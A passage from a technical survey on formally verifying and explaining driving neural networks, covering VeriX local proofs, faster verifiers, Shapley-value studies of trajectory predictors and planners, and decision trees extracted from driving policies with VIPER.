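A safety constraint has to hold throughout the operational design domain, but a VeriX proof covers only one image and slight variations of it. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a 0.5 percent change is little more than one step. The next frame from a moving camera will normally differ by more than that, so the proof will not normally cover it.

The bound also limits changes to pixel values, and these changes correspond poorly to changes on the road. A raindrop on the lens can turn a dark pixel white, and fog lightens a large part of the image. An $\varepsilon$ large enough to include such images would also include a vast number of meaningless ones, and few pixels could then vary without changing the output.

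Another problem is that the proof holds only if the pixels in the explanation do not change at all. A change in the weather would alter those pixels too, so the definition does not support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that their taxiing result would cover modest weather-related changes in brightness. An optimal explanation that contains any pixels is evidence of fragility, since each of those pixels comes with a counterexample within $\varepsilon$. The best result for safety is an empty explanation, which means that the output cannot change even if every pixel varies within $\varepsilon$.

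Empty explanations can be rare. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) examined a network that classifies handwritten digits. Only 4 percent of correctly classified digits kept their label when all pixels could vary within a bound of 5 percent. Training the network on deliberately misleading images raised this share to 52.3 percent.

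An output can be wrong even when its explanation is empty. After the same training, 2 percent of the misclassified digits also had a provably stable label. In one taxiing image, the aircraft was 1.75 m from the centreline and the network estimated 1.55 m, an error of 0.2 m. A proof that the estimate moves by at most 0.5 m would still allow an error of 0.7 m.

The size of an explanation may help reveal a mistake. In the original digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct labels and 399 for wrong ones. A simple classifier that used explanation size and the network's confidence recognised wrong labels with 82 percent accuracy for digits and 73 percent for traffic signs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is a statistical pattern, like ThirdEye's alarm, and the proof does not cover it.

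### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

In the four-pixel example, sorting the pixels by weight finds the smallest explanation because the score is a weighted sum. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), by Barceló and colleagues, proves that a smallest explanation can always be computed quickly for linear models. Its results concern a stricter kind of explanation, in which the remaining features may take any value. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) states the task as a yes-or-no question: given a model, an input and a number $d$, is there a set of at most $d$ features that guarantees the output?

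*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) summarizes results by Barceló and colleagues showing that the question is NP-hard for decision trees and $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for neural networks. NP-hard means that no known method is fast in every case, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of features. Checking whether a particular set works is easy for a decision tree, but for a neural network each check is itself a hard search through the values of the remaining features.

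VeriX avoids the outer search by accepting a minimal explanation instead of the smallest one. It makes one pass through the pixels, so a traffic-sign image requires 1,024 checks. Each check can still take exponential time in the worst case.

A global version of the definition requires a set of features that determines the output for every input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that a model has exactly one such minimal set, whereas a single image can have several minimal local explanations, as in the four-pixel example. But for a camera network, the global set would probably include almost every pixel, because a sign or pedestrian can appear anywhere in the image.

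### Faster methods and larger networks

VeriX+, the system in the 2024 paper, tests pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that a whole batch can vary, VeriX+ doesn't test its pixels separately. If not, VeriX+ splits the batch in half and tries again. It also has a better method for ordering the pixels. On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, with a bound of 1 percent, the two changes reduced the average time from 1,898 to 251 seconds and the explanation from 569 to 356 pixels.

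Bassan and colleagues shrink the network instead. Their method merges neurons that behave alike and calculates how much error this could introduce. Any explanation that the verifier proves for the smaller network also holds for the original. If a proof fails, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This reduced the time per traffic sign image from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds, which is still almost three hours.

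Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use a faster but less exact verifier to free many pixels at once. For each pixel $j$ and each competing label $i$, it calculates an upper bound $c_{ij}$ on how much changing the pixel could help that label. A batch $S$ can vary safely if

$$b_i + \sum_{j \in S} c_{ij} \le 0 \quad \text{for every competing label } i,$$

where $b_i$ is an upper bound on the competing label's lead before any pixel changes, and is negative when the chosen label is ahead. In the four-pixel example, $b$ would be −4.5 and the pixels would contribute 4, 2, 2 and 1, so $x_2$ and $x_4$ could vary together but $x_2$ and $x_1$ could not.

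On a traffic-sign network with two convolutional layers and 20 neurons, FAME took 7.4 seconds and VeriX+ took 185. FAME's explanations were also slightly smaller, at 322 pixels compared with 338. FAME's fast verifier cannot prove that every remaining pixel is necessary, and adding an exact check raised FAME's total time to 138 seconds. On a network without convolutional layers, FAME was again faster, but its explanations were larger than VeriX+'s.

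*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives the clearest evidence on network size. Its method, FaVeX, reuses work from one check in the next and looks for new counterexamples close to earlier ones. On a traffic-sign network with only 20 ReLU neurons, FaVeX took 26 seconds, while testing one pixel at a time took 518. The table shows how FaVeX performed as the networks grew.

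| ReLU neurons | Images | Bound | Pixels in explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Traffic signs | 5% | 352 of 1,024 | 26 s |
| 100 | Traffic signs | 10% | 287 of 1,024 | 30 s |
| About 25,000 | Handwritten digits | 25% | 255 of 784 | 613 s |
| About 230,000 | Handwritten digits | 25% | 457 of 784 | 4,447 s |
| About 230,000 | Small colour photographs | 6.3% | 733 of 1,024 | 6,533 s |

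The results for the largest network are averages over only three images per dataset. The explanations cover more than half of each image, and many of their pixels may be unnecessary. With a limit of 60 seconds per check, the standard procedure ran for four to seven hours per image without finding any counterexamples. FaVeX therefore puts undecided pixels in a separate group and lets them vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For the digits, it found counterexamples for 207 pixels and left 249 undecided.

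The largest network tested has 17.2 million parameters, and its developers trained it to make such proofs easier. Alpamayo 1 has nearly 600 times as many parameters. The experiments also cover only ReLU networks that pass information straight from input to output. De Palma and colleagues write that other designs will need better verifiers.

Choosing a simpler model can help more than using a faster algorithm. A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each feature and adds up the results. For these models, the method in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of checks from one per feature to roughly the logarithm of the number of features, and each check involves only a small network. But a model that scores every pixel separately cannot recognise shapes, so this design suits a short list of measurements, such as speeds and gaps, better than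 a camera image.

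## Trajectory predictors: averaging many local explanations into a global one

A VeriX proof covers only one image and its close variations. One way to cover more of a model's behavior is to explain many individual outputs with the same method and average the results. Researchers have done this with trajectory predictors, models that forecast where a road user will be over the next few seconds. These models can use the road user's past path, a map and information about other road users nearby. A model that does not use the information about others will make the same forecast for a car whether or not a pedestrian is stepping out in front of it.

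### The Shapley value

The individual explanations usually take the form of Shapley values, which come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. In machine learning, the players are the input features, and the winnings are whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as the model's output or its accuracy. Imagine adding the features one at a time and recording how much the result changes as each one joins. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average change over all possible orders:

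$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is a subset without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the result when the model has only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a predictor forecasts a car's position while the car in front brakes. The forecast error depends on which features the predictor has.

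| Features available | Error | Reduction in error, $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 m | 0 m |
| Past path | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Neighbour | 6.0 m | 0 m |
| Map | 5.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Past path and neighbour | 1.5 m | 4.5 m |
| Past path and map | 2.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Neighbour and map | 5.0 m | 1.0 m |
| All three | 0.5 m | 5.5 m |

Three features can be added in six orders. The neighbour reduces the error by 1.5 m in the three orders where the past path comes before it, and by nothing in the other three, so its Shapley value is 0.75 m. The past path reduces the error by 3.0 m when it comes before the neighbour and by 4.5 m when it comes after, which averages 3.75 m. The map reduces it by 1.0 m in every order. Shapley values always add up to the total reduction, which here is 5.5 m.

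Averaging over orders also helps when several road users require the same response, since removing one at a time can hide their influence. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two pedestrians blocking a car's path. With Shapley values, each pedestrian gets half the credit, because whichever is added first accounts for the whole effect, and each comes first in half the orders. The number of combinations doubles with every added feature, so researchers usually sample only some of the orders.

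### Predictors that made no use of neighbours

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, averaged Shapley values over whole datasets to find out what trajectory predictors rely on. They explained each model's accuracy rather than its forecast. They removed the target's past path by replacing it with that of a stationary road user, and removed a neighbour by cutting its link to the target in the graph these models use to combine information about road users.

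A plain average doesn't work for neighbours, because every scene has different ones. Makansi and colleagues therefore took the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaged over scenes:

$$\phi_{\text{social}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \phi(x_j)\Big],$$

where $\phi(x_j)$ is the Shapley value of neighbour $j$. As a control, they inserted a random road user from another scene or another time, which should contribute nothing.

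The study tested three published models (Social-STGCNN, PECNet and Trajectron++) and Trajectron++Edge, a strengthened version of Trajectron++. Two of the datasets, ETH-UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset, consist mainly of people walking or cycling. The third, nuScenes, contains about 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. On all three datasets, the target's own past contributed by far the most. Even the real neighbour that contributed most added almost nothing, about as much as the random neighbour.

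For comparison, they also used a fourth dataset, SportVU, which tracks professional basketball players. The table shows the error at the end of the forecast for the best of several predicted paths. Units differ between datasets, so only the two figures within each row are comparable.

| Model | Dataset | Error with neighbours | Error without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | ETH-UCY | 0.76 | 0.76 |
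| PECNet | Stanford Drone | 15.93 | 15.93 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Trajectron++Edge | nuScenes | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Trajectron++ | SportVU | 5.31 | 8.98 |
| Trajectron++Edge | SportVU | 5.22 | 11.18 |

The basketball results show that two of these designs can learn to use neighbours, so the problem is at least partly in the data. Most people on a pavement or in a lane carry on as before. Once a car has begun to brake for a pedestrian, its own past path already reflects the pedestrian's effect, so information about the pedestrian adds little to the forecast, but the forecast matters most just before the braking starts.

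### Newer predictors

Later predictors do use information about neighbouring road users, though not always well. Roelofs and colleagues, at Google and Waymo, asked five people to mark the road users that affected a self-driving car in recorded scenes. A road user counted as relevant if even one person marked it, yet on average only 13 percent did. The researchers then deleted all the others and ran three predictors again. The error changed by 25 to 38 percent, when it should not have changed at all. These figures average the absolute changes, because the error fell in many scenes and rose in others, and a plain average would have cancelled much of the effect.

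*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) calculated Shapley values for individual neighbours in five recent predictors. It then compared the average error with no neighbours, all neighbours, and only those whose Shapley value showed that they helped.

| Predictor | Dataset | No neighbours | All neighbours | Helpful ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.116 m | 1.053 m | 0.961 m |
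| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.024 m | 0.948 m | 0.882 m |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.893 m | 0.700 m | 0.695 m |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.841 m | 0.673 m | 0.667 m |
| BeTop | Waymo | 1.221 m | 0.988 m | 0.912 m |

Jost and colleagues conclude that helpful and harmful neighbours nearly cancel out. This fairly describes QEANet, where the harmful ones undo about 60 percent of the benefit, but not MTR, where they undo less than 3 percent. Neighbours reduce the error by about 20 percent on the Waymo data and by only 6 or 7 percent on nuScenes. The results in the last column are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers needed the true future path to pick out the helpful neighbours, and this selection would lower the error even if part of the neighbours' effect were noise.

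More worryingly, when Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data from different random starting points, the neighbours that were helpful differed between the five copies almost as much as if they had been picked at random, although each copy was consistent with itself. An engineer therefore can't assume that a global explanation of one version still applies after a software update, even if the design and the data stay the same.

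The models do, however, depend more on relevant road users than on others. Removing the road users that people had marked as relevant changed MTR's error by 61.7 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for removing the rest. Jost and colleagues also added a filter that limits how much information about neighbours reaches the forecast. It lowered the figures slightly, to 58.1 and 11.6 percent, and Jost and colleagues count both reductions as gains in robustness. Only the second is clearly good for safety, because a forecast should change when a relevant pedestrian disappears.

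### Planners that hardly needed their cameras

Planners can take a similar shortcut by relying on the car's own motion. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined planners on nuScenes, where the usual test compares the planned path with a human driver's path. They built Ego-MLP, a small network without camera input that receives only the car's velocity, acceleration, turning and navigation command. They left out the car's past path, which an earlier network of this kind had received, because a human driver had produced it.

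One study compared Ego-MLP with two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, and also ran VAD with blank camera images. Blanking the images is simpler than calculating a Shapley value, since it measures what the cameras add only when all the other inputs are present.

| Planner | Distance from human path | Collisions | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
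| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

The network without cameras came closest to the human path. Halving the speed that VAD received, with the camera images intact, moved its paths to 3.19 m from the human's, which was a far larger effect than blanking every camera. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to the dataset, in which 73.9 percent of the driving is straight ahead. Blanking the images changed the distance only slightly, and they describe the damage as minor, but collisions rose by more than 60 percent and edge crossings by 50 percent. The cameras therefore mattered more for safety than the distance score suggests.

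### Benchmarks in 2026

The same weakness persists in newer models on nuScenes. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed the camera image from Impromptu-VLA, which also receives three seconds of the car's own history as text. The model's error rose by only 7.1 percent. In a simulator that stages near-collisions, its safety score fell by 14.6 percent. This drop is hard to interpret because the model crashed in 76.6 percent of these scenarios with the image and 79.3 percent without it. Shuffling large blocks of the image features improved the score by 8 percent, so some of these differences may be noise.

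Newer benchmarks were supposed to prevent the shortcut. NAVSIM leaves out trivial scenes and scores a planned path for collisions, progress and staying on the road. Bench2Drive requires the model to drive 220 complete routes in a simulator. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested both benchmarks by replacing the current camera images in a planner called DrivoR with stored image features from earlier drives past the same place. The stored features contain the road layout and perhaps the usual level of traffic, but not the cars and pedestrians present at that moment. All three versions in the table also receive the car's own speed and navigation command. RealEngine, another simulator, has a safety test that inserts extra road users into recorded scenes.

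| Input | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive | RealEngine safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 | 53.8 |
| Memories of the place | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 | 28.1 |
| Neither | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 | 39.2 |

On NAVSIM, a planner with memories but no information about current traffic scored almost as well as one with cameras. Löwens and colleagues found two main reasons. NAVSIM v1 scores a single four-second plan, and the car's initial motion often shows that the human driver had already begun to brake. The planner without traffic information also drove more cautiously, which avoids many collisions in so short a time. On Bench2Drive, where each route starts from a standstill and later mistakes build on earlier ones, its score fell by almost half.

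However, Bench2Drive has its own shortcut. It gives models a target point on the route ahead, and some learn to follow it instead of working out where the lane goes. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), the benchmark's controller also steers towards this point, overriding the model. Good steering on Bench2Drive may therefore depend little on the model's planned path.

Some developers have responded by changing the planner. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a design that makes one decision from the scene without using the car's motion and another using both, then combines the two. The last step can still give more weight to the car's motion, so an engineer would need to repeat the blank-camera test to check whether the design works.

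### Using the average to check a constraint

A global explanation of this kind can reveal that a model hardly uses information that a constraint depends on. In the RSS example, a car at 20 m/s needs a gap of 56.5 m. If blanking the sensors never changes a planner's path, the planner will produce the same path whether the car ahead is 60 m or 5 m away. Unless it always brakes, it must break the rule at 5 m.

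Real results are harder to interpret, because a small average effect does not mean there is no effect. Makansi and colleagues add that a Shapley value near zero does not show that neighbours had no influence on the real road user, since the model may have failed to learn that influence. An engineer who already knows the influence exists can treat the low value as a fault in the model. For a rule about giving way, the average should therefore cover only scenes in which a pedestrian was crossing and the car had not yet begun to brake.

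A high value is much weaker evidence because, as with PilotNet and the lane lines, it shows that the model uses the information but not that it responds correctly. If the Shapley value measures the effect on the output instead of on accuracy, it could be high even when the model responds in the wrong direction.

### Rare failures disappear in the average

Suppose that an engineer collects 10,000 scenes with a crossing pedestrian. In a sound predictor, the pedestrian reduces the error by 0.50 m in every scene. A faulty predictor does equally well in 9,900 scenes but ignores the pedestrian in the other 100, perhaps because it is dark. Its average is

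$$\frac{9{,}900 \times 0.50 + 100 \times 0}{10{,}000} = 0.495 \text{ m},$$

which is only 1 percent lower. QEANet's average error varied by about that much between retrained copies, so nobody would investigate such a difference. If the pedestrian contributed 0.51 m in the 9,900 good scenes, the faulty predictor's average would be 0.505 m, higher than the sound one's. Yet a fleet that met 10,000 such scenes a day would ignore a pedestrian 100 times a day.

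Average errors hide real failures in the same way. *SAIL* (2026) reports results for a version of Trajectron++ that forecasts two seconds ahead on nuScenes. Its final error averaged 0.39 m, but in the hardest 1 percent of cases it was 4.43 m, more than the width of a lane. SAIL's own model, designed for rare situations, reduced the error in the hardest 1 percent to 1.58 m.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion et al., 2019) recommends plotting every local value as a separate dot instead of reporting only the average. In a model of mortality risk for 14,407 people, some medical measurements had little importance overall but a very large effect on the predictions for a few individuals. The same plot for the faulty predictor would show a cluster of 100 dots at zero, which an engineer could examine scene by scene. However, the plot can only include recorded scenes, so it would not reveal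 a failure in conditions missing from the dataset.

### Removing a feature can create an impossible scene

Like the deletion tests for heat maps, Shapley values may rely on altered inputs that are unlike anything in the model's training data. Deleting a neighbour usually leaves a believable scene, but replacing a moving car's past path with a stationary one is less realistic, especially on a motorway, and probably exaggerates how much the past path contributes. Comparing errors with and without neighbours avoids this problem because it leaves the past path in place.

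Other methods fill the gap with values from elsewhere in the data. One of them is SAGE, which *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) presents as a way to calculate a global Shapley value without explaining every prediction separately. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives its score for a set of features as

$$v(S) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(X_S, X'_{\bar S}), Y\big)\big] + \text{constant},$$

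where $f$ is the model, $X_S$ are the features that stay, $X'_{\bar S}$ are replacements for the rest, $Y$ is the true outcome and $\ell$ measures the error. If the replacements come from an unrelated scene, a car's past path might run straight through a building on the map.

Unrealistic feature combinations can seriously distort Shapley values. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) describes a test on artificial data in which five of 20 features made certain points unusual. Shapley values calculated with unrealistic combinations gave the wrong explanation, while those restricted to realistic ones correctly ranked the five features highest. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. Researchers took models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, and changed their behaviour only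 on unrealistic inputs. The Shapley values then showed no contribution from that feature, although the models' decisions on real data still depended on it.

Makansi and colleagues checked their results by replacing neighbours with random players from other basketball games instead of deleting them. They reached the same conclusions, but tested only one model on one dataset. Li and colleagues also fed VAD blank camera images and a speed of 100 m/s. These inputs are far outside normal driving, so VAD's reaction to them may be a poor guide to how the planner weighs its inputs on an ordinary road.

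## Decision trees extracted from driving policies

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the gap below 60 m?", in which each sequence of answers leads to a leaf that specifies an action. The tree is a global explanation because it gives an action for every possible input. An engineer can check every branch, so rare failures are not hidden as they can be in an average.

Researchers usually extract such trees from policies. A policy is a function that takes the current state, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and returns an action. Many neural policies are trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a simulator. The extracted tree is a surrogate for the policy's neural network.

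### How VIPER extracts a tree

The simplest method would be to record the network driving and fit a tree to the recordings. But this runs into the usual problem of imitation learning, because the tree's small mistakes lead to states missing from the recordings. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on an earlier method called DAgger, which lets the learner act and then looks up what the expert would have done. Their method, VIPER, also gives more weight to states where a wrong action is costly. It works as follows:

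1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the states it reaches. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would choose, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Calculate a weight for each state, and draw a training set in which states with high weights appear more often.
4. Fit a new tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly picks the test that best separates the actions.
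5. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state $s$ is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward if the car takes action $a$ now and follows the network afterwards, and $V(s)$ is the total if it follows the network from the start. Suppose a car is 5 m behind a lorry. Braking leads to a total reward of 90 and accelerating leads to a crash and a reward of 0, so the weight is 90. On an empty road, the best action might be worth 90 and the worst 89, for a weight of 1. The first state is then 90 times as likely to enter the training set.

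The weights make the trees much smaller. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves) for a perfect score, while DAgger without weights needed 7,967. The mathematical guarantee for this kind of weighting does not extend to decision trees, so VIPER may produce a poor tree. Later proofs about the tree are still valid because the verifier examines only the finished tree.

### Checking a small tree by hand

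Each test in an ordinary decision tree compares one input with a threshold. The tests therefore divide the possible states into boxes, one for each leaf, and the tree outputs the same action everywhere in a box. To verify a rule about single decisions, an engineer only has to find the worst state in each box.

Take a tree that controls following distance from the car's speed $v$ and the gap $g$. Assume that both cars travel at the same speed, up to 30 m/s, and use the response time and braking rates from the earlier RSS example. The minimum gap then simplifies to

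$$d_{\min} = \frac{v^2}{16} + 1.5v + 1.5.$$

If we ignore the response time, the constraint requires the car to brake at 4 m/s² or more whenever $g < d_{\min}$. The tree has four branches.

| Speed | Gap | Action | Largest $d_{\min}$ in the branch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m/s | Below 25 m | Brake at 4 m/s² | 22.75 m | Holds |
| Up to 10 m/s | 25 m or more | Keep speed | 22.75 m | Holds |
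| Above 10 m/s | Below 60 m | Brake at 4 m/s² | 102.75 m | Holds |
| Above 10 m/s | 60 m or more | Keep speed | 102.75 m | Broken |

The first and third branches cannot break the rule because they always brake hard enough. The second cannot break it either, because the gap is at least 25 m and the rule never requires more than 22.75 m there. The fourth branch fails at high speed. At 25 m/s with a gap of 70 m, the car keeps its speed although the minimum gap is 78.1 m. A road test at 20 m/s would have missed this failure, because the required gap at that speed is only 56.5 m.

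An engineer can repair the tree by splitting its last two branches at 20 m/s and raising the braking threshold above that speed to 103 m. Every branch then passes, but at 21 m/s the car brakes hard at a gap of 100 m when about 61 m would be enough. More branches would follow the curve of $d_{\min}$ more closely but make the tree harder to read. Supplying $g - d_{\min}$ as an input would reduce the rule to one test, so readability depends partly on which quantities the tree receives.

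The result also depends on the assumption of equal speeds. If the car ahead is stationary, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs a gap of 29 m, but under the second branch it maintains its speed at a gap of 26 m. The tree has no input for the other car's speed, so it cannot distinguish a stationary car from one moving at the same speed.

Checking single decisions is enough here because the RSS theorem covers what happens over time. Most properties have no such theorem. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that verification must also account for how a policy's actions change the situations it faces next.

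### Proofs that follow a tree over time

Bastani and colleagues proved a property of this kind for a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to return a ball that bounces off the other three sides. The state consists of five numbers, two each for the ball's position and velocity and one for the paddle's position. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests.

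To prove that the paddle never misses, they showed that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 time steps. The same argument then applies to every later bounce. They wrote the tree and the ball's motion as logical formulas and gave them to the solver Z3, which searched for a starting state from which the ball fails to return. If no such state exists, the property holds for all the infinitely many starting states.

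Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers found that they could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this region or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, the proof succeeded in under five seconds.

They also examined cart-pole, in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole, and the full Atari game. The table shows how the proofs differ.

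| Task | What the researchers proved | Time | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | The paddle never misses the ball | Under 5 s | The ball has a minimum vertical speed |
| Cart-pole, moving right | The pole stays up | 1.5 s | Ten time steps, linearised motion |
| Cart-pole, balancing | The system returns to rest after a small disturbance | 3.9 s | Approximate equations of motion |
| Atari Pong | Small changes to the state do not change the action | Under 2.9 s per state | Five states |

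Only the first proof rules out failure for the entire game. The Atari result is a local guarantee like VeriX's, because the researchers had no equations for how that game evolves. For comparison, they ran Reluplex, an early verifier for neural networks, on a network that played the same game. Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

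### A tree for overtaking on the motorway

*Can you trust your autonomous car?* (Schmidt, Kontes et al., 2021) applies this approach to driving. The policy has to overtake several vehicles on a road such as a motorway (Fraunhofer IIS, *AI framework for autonomous systems*). It must choose when to change lanes, and the car ahead may also pull out to overtake.

The method, SafeVIPER, has three stages. First, reinforcement learning trains a network under a constraint that makes it keep a safe distance. Next, a version of VIPER with three added safety measures extracts a tree. Finally, a solver receives one formula that combines the tree, the motion of the vehicles and the definition of an accident:

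$$\text{tree} \;\wedge\; \text{motion} \;\wedge\; \text{accident}.$$

If no combination of values makes all three parts true, the tree cannot cause an accident in the modelled world. Schmidt and colleagues report that the extracted policy passed this check, avoiding all catastrophic events under linearised dynamics. They also found the tree safer than the network they extracted it from, even though they had trained that network for safety.

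This second result is good news for a car that drives with the tree, but it shows that the tree and the network behave differently, so the proof cannot certify the network. The proof also covers only accidents, not unsafe gaps that do not cause one.

"Linearised" means that the next state in the model is a weighted sum of the current state and the action. Real cars do not move this way. For example, a car travelling at speed $v$ and at an angle $\theta$ to its lane moves sideways at $v \sin\theta$, but a linear model treats $v$ as fixed and replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$ (in radians). Replacing the sine adds an error of about 0.1 percent at 5 degrees and 5 percent at 30 degrees, so the model is much more accurate for a gentle lane change than for an emergency swerve. To extend the proof to a real car, an engineer would have to bound the total error and show that the tree remains safe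 within that bound.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff use a similar approximation and restrict the angle to keep the error below 1 percent. They also recommend comparing a simplified model with recordings from the real vehicle to ensure that the model includes everything the vehicle can do.

A proof about overtaking must also make assumptions about other drivers. Wang and Althoff discuss this problem for safety layers that correct a policy's actions, and it applies equally to a proof about a tree. If the model includes only the most likely behaviour of other drivers, the guarantee fails when someone does something else. If it assumes the worst at every moment, it becomes impractical over longer periods, because the other cars could be almost anywhere. Wang and Althoff's system considers every physically possible movement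 that obeys the traffic rules, so it doesn't account for drivers who break them.

### Trees trained directly

If a decision tree will drive the car, it may be unnecessary to train a neural network first and extract the tree from it. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) trained trees directly by reinforcement learning. This is difficult because neural-network training methods need gradients, and a tree's yes-or-no tests don't provide useful ones, since changing a threshold slightly usually leaves the action the same.

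Earlier researchers trained "soft" trees, in which each test combines all the inputs and returns a probability:

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(w \cdot x - b)}},$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $w$ their weights, $b$ a threshold and $\alpha$ the steepness. After training, they converted the soft tree into an ordinary one by keeping only the input with the largest weight in each test and making the answer strict. This can change the policy drastically. In a lane-keeping task, a soft tree earned an average reward of 464.7 and the converted version earned −43,526.

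Paleja and colleagues avoid this by making the tests strict throughout training. The algorithm treats the tests as soft only when it calculates gradients to update the weights. Suppose a test has weights 2 and 1 and a threshold of 1. The tree keeps the first input and checks whether $2x_1 - 1 > 0$, or $x_1 > 0.5$. After training, an engineer therefore reads the same tree whose driving was rewarded during training.

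The leaves of Interpretable Continuous Control Trees contain short formulas instead of fixed actions. In a tree for landing a spacecraft, one leaf sets the main engine to 2.1 times the tilt angle plus 0.2. A driving tree can likewise adjust its steering or acceleration smoothly without a separate leaf for every value.

The researchers tested the trees on four simulated driving tasks. In one, the car must follow a curving lane, and in the other three it must smooth the flow of traffic on a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring and a figure-8 track. The table compares the largest network with a control tree that uses two inputs per leaf formula, and with an ordinary tree trained with DAgger to copy the network.

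| Task | Reward, network | Reward, control tree | Reward, copied tree | Parameters, network | Parameters, control tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 478.2 | 458.5 | 395.2 | 69,377 | 125 |
| Single-lane ring | 121.7 | 121.9 | 121.5 | 77,569 | 125 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,011.9 | 1,280.4 | 1,249.4 | 83,458 | 205 |
| Figure-8 | 1,104.3 | 1,088.6 | 1,113.8 | 73,473 | 125 |

The control trees performed about as well as networks with roughly 400 to 600 times as many parameters. Paleja and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 33 percent, but that figure appears to compare a tree on the multi-lane ring with the average of three networks, one of which had only 221 parameters and did badly. The best of the three networks scored 1,239.5, only about 3 percent less than the best tree.

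Small networks can also save parameters. A network with 127 parameters scored 474.7 in lane keeping, more than the 125-parameter control tree. The stronger argument for the tree is that an engineer can follow its tests. In a demonstration with 14 small robot cars on a figure-8 track, a display highlighted the active tests and leaf as a car moved.

These experiments measured reward, which does not show that a safety constraint holds in every state. Paleja and colleagues argue that developers could verify the trees, and cite earlier work showing that the time to verify similar models grows linearly with their size. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), a later paper on the same trees, also describes safety guarantees as a possibility.

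### The fidelity gap

A proof about an extracted tree applies to the network only where both output the same action. If they agree on 99 percent of decisions and the car makes ten decisions a second, 360 of the 36,000 decisions made each hour fall outside the proof. Many of these may be harmless, such as braking slightly earlier than the tree would, but the proof does not show which ones are dangerous. Even at 99.99 percent agreement, three or four decisions an hour would fall outside the proof.

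When a property concerns a sequence of states, one disagreement between the network and the tree can affect later steps. The cart-pole proof covers only runs that start with the pole nearly upright and the cart nearly still. If the network took a different action from the tree and moved the system outside the states the proof covers, the guarantee would no longer apply, even if the two agreed on every later action.

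In the simplified Pong game, the missed ball was a fault in the tree that the original network did not share. Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had other faults. An engineer who used the tree only to explain the network would have blamed the network for an error it did not make. The repaired tree could also hide a real error in the network.

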